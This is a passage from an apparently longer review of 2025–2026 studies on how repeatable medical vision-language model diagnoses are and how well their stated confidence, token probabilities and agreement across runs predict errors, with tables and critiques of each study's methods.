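|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0.64 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 0.53 |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | −0.01 |

These kappas measure agreement in the points awarded, not in the diagnoses. A model that names three different wrong diseases in three runs gets zero points each time and counts as consistent, so the kappas may understate how much the diagnoses varied.

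Datta and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.1 as poorly reproducible, but its kappa is mostly a result of its low score. It averaged 1% over 150 answers, so at most about four answers could have earned any points. It must therefore have scored zero in all three runs on at least 46 of the 50 cases, which makes its scores the most consistent of the five models. Its kappa doesn't measure whether it kept naming the same wrong disease.

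### Tissue and cells under the microscope

There is less evidence on repeated runs for pathology than for radiology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each classified 58 images of breast tissue as benign or malignant five times. Average accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 55.2% for calling every image benign. Pooling five runs makes the average more reliable, but it doesn't show how often a model changed its answer for the same patient.

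In cytology, the study of individual cells, *Artificial intelligence‐enabled cytopathological interpretation of fluorescence microscopy images* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet assessed 500 images. The researchers set the temperature to 0.3 to make its answers more consistent. As the example with "benign" and "malignant" shows, answers can still vary a good deal at that setting when the model gives them similar probabilities.

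*Digital Registrar* gives more detailed figures for written pathology reports. A language model processed the same reports 30 times, and one of its tasks was to decide which were eligible for a cancer registry. The intraclass correlation was 0.996 for the average of 30 runs but 0.889 for a single run, which is the figure a laboratory should expect if it runs the model once.

Yurdem, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Level Uncertainty Quantification in Vision-Language Models for Histopathology Image Analysis*, studied the logits behind the answers rather than the text. They asked three models three questions of increasing difficulty about each of 100 tissue images, at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. Each model answered every combination 30 times, giving 99,000 answers per model. The researchers then compared the logits from every pair of runs. One of their measures, cosine similarity, is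 1 when two lists of logits point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

VILA-M3, which the study classes as a general model, and LLaVA-Med became much less consistent as the temperature rose. At a temperature of 1, VILA-M3's similarity was between 0.35 and 0.56, depending on the question, and LLaVA-Med's was close to zero on the hardest one. PRISM, a much smaller model built for pathology, stayed above 0.9 on all three questions. (It has no connection with Koyun's study of the same name, which tested foundation models at different hospitals.)

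The contrast is suggestive, but the models were not compared on equal terms. Temperature hardly changes PRISM's output, so the researchers describe adding random noise or dropout to make it vary. They also rescaled every measure separately for each model, so 0.9 may not mean the same amount of variation for two models. The method also compares runs token by token, so if one answer begins "malignant cells are present" and another "the cells are malignant", the logits differ from the second token onwards although the diagnosis is the same. Yurdem and colleagues measured only variation, so PRISM could be giving the same wrong answer each time.

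### Giving different models the same documents

A hospital may also switch from one company's model to another's. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieved documents make different models agree. They gave 34 language models 169 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered each question twice, once unaided and once with a report that an automated system had compiled from a radiology reference collection. All the models received the same report for a given question.

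| | Unaided | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models choosing the most popular answer, median | 85% | 97% |
| Share of models answering correctly, mean | 74% | 81% |
| Questions that at least a large minority of models failed to get right, as "low robustness" | 9% | 11% |

When the models had the report, typically 33 of the 34 chose the same answer. Agreement rose on 106 questions, and the most popular answer was right on 95 of them. On the other 11, the models agreed more but the most popular answer was wrong. This is consistent with the small rise in low-robustness questions, which are those that few models answered correctly.

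Weaker models gained most. Ministral-8B rose from 54% to 76%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88% to 84%, a drop small enough to be chance. Because every model was given the same report, a misleading passage could cause errors in all of them, just as shared training images produce shared errors in retrained classifiers. Each model answered only once under each condition, so some of the original disagreement may have been variation between runs.

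### What one benchmark run can tell a hospital

A single run gives a rough estimate of a model's average accuracy on one set of cases, with one wording of the question and one version of the model. On small benchmarks, the choice of cases often affects the result more than the choice of run. Gemini 3.0 Pro's three runs on Radiology's Last Exam ranged from 52% to 60%, but with only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval around its 57% average extends up to about 14 points either way. Repeating the same 50 cases cannot narrow that interval much. Small differences between models are therefore not very reliable, and *Same Patient, Different Order* cites work showing that leaderboards based on single runs misrank pairs of models often enough to justify repeated runs.

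One run cannot show how often a model would change its answer about a patient. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate. The first always fails on the same fifth of patients, so asking again never helps. The second has an 80% chance of being right about each patient on each run, so for 32% of patients, one of two runs will be right and the other wrong. Taking the majority answer of three runs would raise the second model's accuracy to about 90% and leave the first at 80%.

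Real models seem to lie between these extremes. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, taking a majority vote over 20 runs raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's correct diagnoses from 46 to 52 out of 94 cases. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 70 to 68. The changes for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o were not statistically significant. Voting helps only when the model's most common answer is the right diagnosis.

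A hospital can measure repeatability without knowing the true diagnoses. If it submits 200 of its own cases twice with the same wording and 20 answers change, the rate of changed answers is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. It would need to record the model version, settings and date, and repeat the test after every update.

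## Whether a vision-language model's stated confidence or consistency predicts its errors, 2025 to 2026

If a vision-language model changes its answer more often on cases it gets wrong, running it several times on each case could show doctors which answers to check. The model can also rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested both signals on medical images, mostly with multiple-choice or yes/no questions.

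### Where the signal comes from

There are several ways to get a confidence score from such a model:

- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a number along with the answer. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as text, so it need not match the probabilities behind the answer.
- **Token probability.** This is the model's own probability for the token that decides the answer, such as "B" in a multiple-choice question. It is the nearest equivalent of a classifier's softmax score. Some commercial services don't reveal it.
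- **Agreement over repeated runs.** The software asks the same question several times and records the share of runs that gave the most common answer.
- **Agreement over rewordings.** The software asks the question in different words and again records the share.
- **A combination**, such as agreement multiplied by stated confidence.

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can also train a probe, a small network that uses those values to predict whether the model's answer is right.

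*Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of language models trained on human feedback was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Vision-language models usually state much too high a confidence in their answers about medical images. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six models on 4,102 images, nearly all of them brain MRI slices. The models answered almost every question, and their average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. Depending on the model, 33% to 46% of all answers were wrong but highly confident. The most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun (2026) found overconfidence across three model families and a wide range of model sizes. Using larger models or different prompts did not remove it.

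Since recalibration can correct overconfidence but not a poor ranking of errors, confidence AUROC is the more important test.

### Twenty answers to each of 94 cases

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Taewon Han and three colleagues at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul compared several confidence measures and tested majority votes over 20 runs per case. Four models answered 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's quizzes and stated their confidence in each answer.

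Their combined score multiplies how often an answer appears by the average confidence stated for it:

score = (number of runs giving the answer × average stated confidence) / total runs

Suppose 12 of 20 runs give diagnosis A with an average confidence of 80%, and 8 give B with an average of 90%. A scores 12 × 80 / 20 = 48 and B scores 8 × 90 / 20 = 36, so the system answers A with a score of 48. The less common answer can also have the higher score. If 11 runs give A at 70% and 9 give B at 90%, A scores 38.5 and B scores 40.5, so the system answers B.

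The first table gives the confidence AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Confidence stated in the first run | Share of runs giving the most common answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) | 0.79 (0.68–0.90) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 (0.61–0.83) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.77 (0.67–0.87) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 (0.60–0.81) | 0.67 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.79) |
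| GPT-4o | 0.60 (0.49–0.70) | 0.58 (0.46–0.69) | 0.63 (0.51–0.75) |

The second gives the ECE.

| Model | Confidence stated in the first run | Share of runs giving the most common answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.21 (0.12–0.30) | 0.17 (0.11–0.26) | 0.12 (0.07–0.21) |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 (0.10–0.28) | 0.21 (0.13–0.30) | 0.10 (0.07–0.21) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.34 (0.24–0.44) | 0.30 (0.23–0.40) | 0.19 (0.13–0.31) |
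| GPT-4o | 0.47 (0.37–0.57) | 0.41 (0.33–0.54) | 0.36 (0.27–0.47) |

For Gemini 3 Pro, agreement across 20 runs predicted errors clearly better than stated confidence, which on the first run ranked errors little better than chance. For GPT-5 and Claude, the confidence stated in one run did about as well as agreement across 20. That may be partly luck, because averaging the confidence over all the runs that gave the most common answer lowered the AUROC to 0.66 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for Claude, though it raised Gemini's to 0.66.

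The evidence for the combined score is weaker than it appears from the tables. Han and colleagues devised the score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, as they acknowledge. Its AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.05 higher than that of agreement alone. Its ECE is lower partly because the score is a product of two fractions, which is never larger than either of them. It therefore lowers the confidence of models that tend to be overconfident, whether or not it adds information about individual cases.

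Repeated runs are also slow. GPT-5 took about 70 seconds to answer once and almost half an hour, on average, to answer 20 times, although a few stalled requests inflated the second figure. About ten runs were enough for stable results.

Tests of confidence on medical images lag behind model releases. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions have since replaced them.

### The same number for nearly every tile

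Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, tested whether medical training makes a model's stated confidence better at predicting its errors. They compared MedGemma, Google's open medical model, with Gemma 3, the general model it is based on. Both models sorted small tiles of bowel tissue into nine types, such as tumour, muscle and fat, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The study used one set of 10,004 tiles and a second set of 7,180 tiles from other patients.

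| | MedGemma, first and second set | Gemma 3, first and second set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.6%, 35.2% | 35.5%, 30.9% |
| Confidence AUROC | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.70, 0.71 |
| Accuracy after withholding the least confident 15% | 40.7%, 35.7% | 40.4%, 35.6% |

MedGemma gave 96% of the tiles a confidence of 95, so its scores could hardly be used to rank its answers. Gemma 3 was less accurate, but it used nine different confidence values, and its answers were right more often when it gave a higher value.

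ECE did not reveal this difference, as it was 0.55 for MedGemma and 0.54 for Gemma 3. Temperature scaling lowered MedGemma's ECE to 0.106 without making its confidence more useful. The fitted temperature rose to 200, the highest value the software allowed, which moved every confidence close to 50%, so a doctor would see about the same number beside every tile. The remaining ECE was roughly the gap between 50% and the model's accuracy.

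The tissue type MedGemma named predicted whether its answer was right better than its stated confidence did. For example, only 23% of its "smooth muscle" answers in the first set were right. The researchers ranked the tiles in the second set by how often the model had been right in the first set when it named the same tissue type. Averaged over all shares of tiles answered, accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 38.9% when they ranked the tiles by stated confidence.

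Medical training may not have caused the difference between the models. The researchers used both through a university server that did not identify the exact versions, so the models may have differed in other ways.

### A different prompt brings the signal back

Telling MedGemma to lower its confidence when a tile was ambiguous changed its average stated confidence only from 95.2 to 95.1. Sinhal and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed the tissue types alphabetically, required step-by-step reasoning and gave rules for telling similar tissues apart. With that prompt, the confidence AUROC rose to 0.61 on the first set and 0.65 on the second. Four other prompts that only reworded the original instructions did not make the stated confidence useful.

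The study did not test the parts of the restructured prompt separately, so the reason it helped is uncertain. The reasoning steps and rules may make the model compare similar tissues before it writes a confidence score, so the score can depend on how clearly one tissue fits. The researchers had chosen the original prompt for its performance at naming tissues, without looking at the confidence it produced. The restructured prompt gave the better confidence signal but the worst accuracy, about 27%.

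Agreement between MedGemma's answers to different prompts also helped predict its errors, because the answers varied even when its stated confidence did not. The researchers compared five prompts on 1,800 tiles from each set and weighted the results to represent the full sets. In the first set, all five prompts produced the same answer on 10.8% of tiles, and that answer was right 78.1% of the time. On 13.4% of tiles, no more than two prompts produced the same answer, and the most common answer was right 17.6% of the time.

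Much of this signal came from the restructured prompt, which tended to give a different answer when the other prompts were wrong. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from withholding the tiles with the least agreement instead of withholding tiles at random, averaged over all shares of tiles answered.

| Prompts compared | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 12.3 | 10.6 |
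| Without the restructured prompt | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| Five that differ only in wording | 10.0 | 5.4 |

The 5.4 is uncertain because the second set's tiles came from only 25 slides, and tiles from one slide tend to resemble each other.

These averages include cases where the system answered too few tiles for ordinary use. When it withheld answers for the 30% of tiles with the least agreement, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 45.4% on the first set but only from 34.9% to 35.8% on the second. Withholding answers based on Gemma 3's stated confidence raised accuracy by at most 9.5 points on the first set and 8.8 on the second over a similar range, and it took one request per tile instead of five.

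MedGemma's token probabilities did not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On a sample from the second set, 57.5% of its answers were "smooth muscle". These had an average token probability of 0.94, but only 13% were right. Its "background" and "fat" answers had lower averages, 0.81 and 0.84, and were right 88% of the time. Ranking all the tiles together by token probability therefore put many of the errors at the top.

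Both models were too inaccurate for us to learn much from these results about a system that a hospital might use. Even when the answers to all five prompts agreed, more than a fifth were wrong, and MedGemma almost never identified three of the nine tissue types correctly. An ordinary network trained on labelled tiles was right on 91% of the second set. When most answers are wrong, a signal can look useful by picking out a few easy tissue types, which is a different task from finding the rare mistakes of a model that is right 95% of the time.

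### Consistent answers that ignore the image

A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question because it has learned which answer is common. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, show how to detect this with an image-removal test:

1. Ask a yes/no question about an X-ray, then ask it again in several other wordings. The answer is consistent if it never changes.
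2. Ask the original question without the X-ray. If the answer is still the same, it may not depend on the image.

The researchers tested versions of MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model. The table gives results for PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from Spain, where the right answer to 81% of the questions was "yes".

| | MedGemma (4B) | The same model, trained for consistency | LLaVA-Rad |
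|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed with the wording | 81.7% | 23.8% | 1.5% |
| Answer the same without the image | 43% | 79% | 99% |
| Consistent, and the same without the image | 9.1% | 60.7% | 98.5% |
| Accuracy | 42.3% | 41.5% | 82.6% |

A program that always answered "yes" would be right about 81% of the time and would never change its answer, so a hospital that checked only consistency and accuracy could not tell whether a model uses the image. LLaVA-Rad looks by far the most reliable on those two measures. Confidence scores would not expose the problem either, because across the models, average uncertainty was lower for consistent answers that stayed the same when the image was removed than for image-dependent answers that changed with the wording. A system that abstained on uncertain cases would tend to keep the answers that did not need the image.

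The researchers report a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between how often a model's answers change with the wording and how often they are consistent but unaffected by removing the image. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because if 81.7% of a model's answers change with the wording, at most 18.3% can be consistent but unaffected by removing the image. The second row of the table avoids this problem by counting all answers, and its figure still rises from 43% to 79% after training for consistency. The training rewarded the model for giving the same answer to every wording, which a model can easily do by ignoring the image.

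The image-removal test can also wrongly suggest that a model ignores the image. Suppose a model reads every X-ray perfectly but answers "yes" whenever the image is missing. On PadChest, 81% of its answers would be the same without the image, even though it had used the image every time. LLaVA-Rad's probabilities did shift when the X-ray was missing, but rarely by enough to change the answer.

Showing the model another patient's X-ray is a better check, because a model that uses the image should often change its answer when the new X-ray lacks the finding. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with five random replacements per question. Of the consistent answers that had stayed the same when the image was removed, 78% to 97% also stayed the same after the swap, depending on the model and dataset. The range was 26% to 77% for consistent answers that had depended on the image.

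In *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of reworded medical questions, some kinds of rewording changed models' answers much more often than others, and this difference was larger than the difference between most models. Agreement rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that reword questions differently.

The bowel tissue study is less open to this objection because every tile came with the same five prompts, so only the image could make agreement vary from tile to tile. When Sinhal and colleagues removed the image, each prompt produced the same answer all ten times. When they swapped the images of 360 tiles, 98.6% of the answers matched the model's earlier answers for the new image. They also shuffled the pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the tissue structure. Agreement still predicted errors slightly better than chance, so a small part of the signal came from colour alone.

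### Signals are weakest where models are least accurate

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (visual question answering), Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) compared eight uncertainty measures on 12 models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image. The token probability of the chosen option was among the best signals for ranking errors on 11 of the 12 models, even though it needs only one run. Its confidence AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, with the highest value coming from the most accurate model, which answered 47% of the questions correctly. The two medical models, both versions of MedGemma, had AUROCs below 0.60 and were the worst calibrated overall.

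The researchers then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but uncertainty barely rose. Similarly, a classifier can give a confident answer when shown a disease missing from its categories. However, uncertainty on the original question helped predict which answers would change in this test.

### How many answers a hospital could accept without review

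A confidence AUROC of 0.65 is hard to translate into work saved. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) calculated a more practical measure, the share of answers a hospital could accept without review while keeping their error rate at or below 20%. In the current version of the paper, that share is 11.5% for radiology and zero for pathology. Sinhal and colleagues cite an earlier version as finding that a model could "safely defer" a quarter of radiology cases and almost no pathology cases. Deferring a case usually means passing it to a doctor, but here it means accepting the model's answer without a doctor's review.

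The researchers tested nine signals on five open models. For each signal, the software tries 100 cut-offs on questions with known answers. It calculates an upper limit, allowing for chance, for the error rate among answers that score above each cut-off. It then keeps the cut-off that accepts the most answers with a limit of 20% or less. Mehrtens and colleagues recommended this kind of procedure for ordinary classifiers.

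The table shows five of the signals. The radiology questions are about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. The shares are calculated with the same cut-off for all five models.

| Signal | Confidence AUROC, radiology | Accepted without review, radiology | Confidence AUROC, pathology | Accepted without review, pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.66 | 11.5% | 0.65 | 0% |
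| Model's probability that its own answer is right | 0.65 | 9.9% | 0.56 | 0% |
| Stated confidence, asked for separately | 0.63 | 0% | 0.57 | 0% |
| Average confidence over ten rewordings and the original | 0.63 | 3.6% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Best probe on radiology, trained on everyday photographs | 0.70 | 6.0% | 0.59 | 0% |

The probe had the highest AUROC on radiology but let fewer answers through than token probability did. This can happen because AUROC averages over all answers, while only the most confident ones matter here.

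The earlier figure of a quarter may have come from treating the five models' answers to each question as independent, a method the current version rejects. Several models can get the same hard question wrong, so treating their answers as independent made the data look more conclusive than they were. This raised the accepted share for the probe from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the error rate on new questions was then 20.9%, above the limit.

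The pooled figures also understate what a hospital could get from one good model. With its own cut-off and best signal, each of the three most accurate models could have 48% to 55% of its radiology answers accepted, but this was with a limit of one error in five, which is very loose for medicine. At a 10% limit, the best single model had 26.9% of its answers accepted, after the researchers had retrained a probe on medical questions. At 5%, no answers qualified. The radiology test also had about 12 questions per image and used the same images for choosing cut-offs and for testing, so the guarantee covers new questions about images already used to choose the cut-offs.

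Local data can help. Using half of 1,000 labelled radiology questions to retrain the probe and half to set the cut-off raised the pooled share from 6.8% to 37.6%. On pathology, it rose from zero to 11.4% with 2,500 questions. For one model whose signal was already good, splitting 500 questions this way gave an accepted share of 5.1%, compared with 48.7% when all the questions were used to set the cut-off.

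A signal can rank answers well by separating easy questions from hard ones, with little use of the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the question alone, without the image or the model's answer. It reached a confidence AUROC of 0.79 on radiology, higher than any of the nine original signals.

The models themselves did use the images, since they lost 61% of their right answers when the researchers replaced the images with a black picture. In another test, the researchers used unrelated photographs instead. The answers that stayed the same were slightly less accurate than the rest, but none of the trained probes gave them lower confidence. Only the model's probability that its own answer was right was significantly lower for them, by 1.4 percentage points.

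### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to state more realistic confidence levels. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, use the image-removal idea during training. They prepare four versions of each multiple-choice question, pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answers each version ten times, and they use the share of right answers as the target for its stated confidence.

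Training penalises the gap between the stated confidence and this target. It also penalises confidence and accuracy changing by different amounts between versions. For example, if the model is right eight times out of ten with the image and three times out of ten with the black one, its confidence should fall by 0.5. Two more penalties keep the confidence from drifting towards 0 or 1 and keep the model's answers close to the original ones.

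The table gives results for a small version of MedGemma, before and after training on questions from OmniMedVQA.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5%, 80.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.63, 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5%, 46.3% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.53, 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA, the hardest | 23.8%, 23.4% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.49, 0.51 |

On questions like those used in training, the model's stated confidence became very good at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its ECE rose slightly. On the other two sets, the ECE fell sharply, but the separation improved much less. Training seems to have lowered the model's stated confidence in general, and this effect carries over to new questions more easily than the improved separation does.

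*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies such training to radiology reports, using reinforcement learning to reward a model for well-judged confidence. It reports an ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the model without this training. Calibration was harder for single sentences than for whole reports.

None of the methods that Senoglu and colleagues compared could detect errors on MedXpertQA, where every confidence AUROC was close to 0.5. After the team trained MedGemma, its average stated confidence on those questions fell from as much as 89% to at most about 42%, but its wrong answers still got about the same confidence as its right ones.
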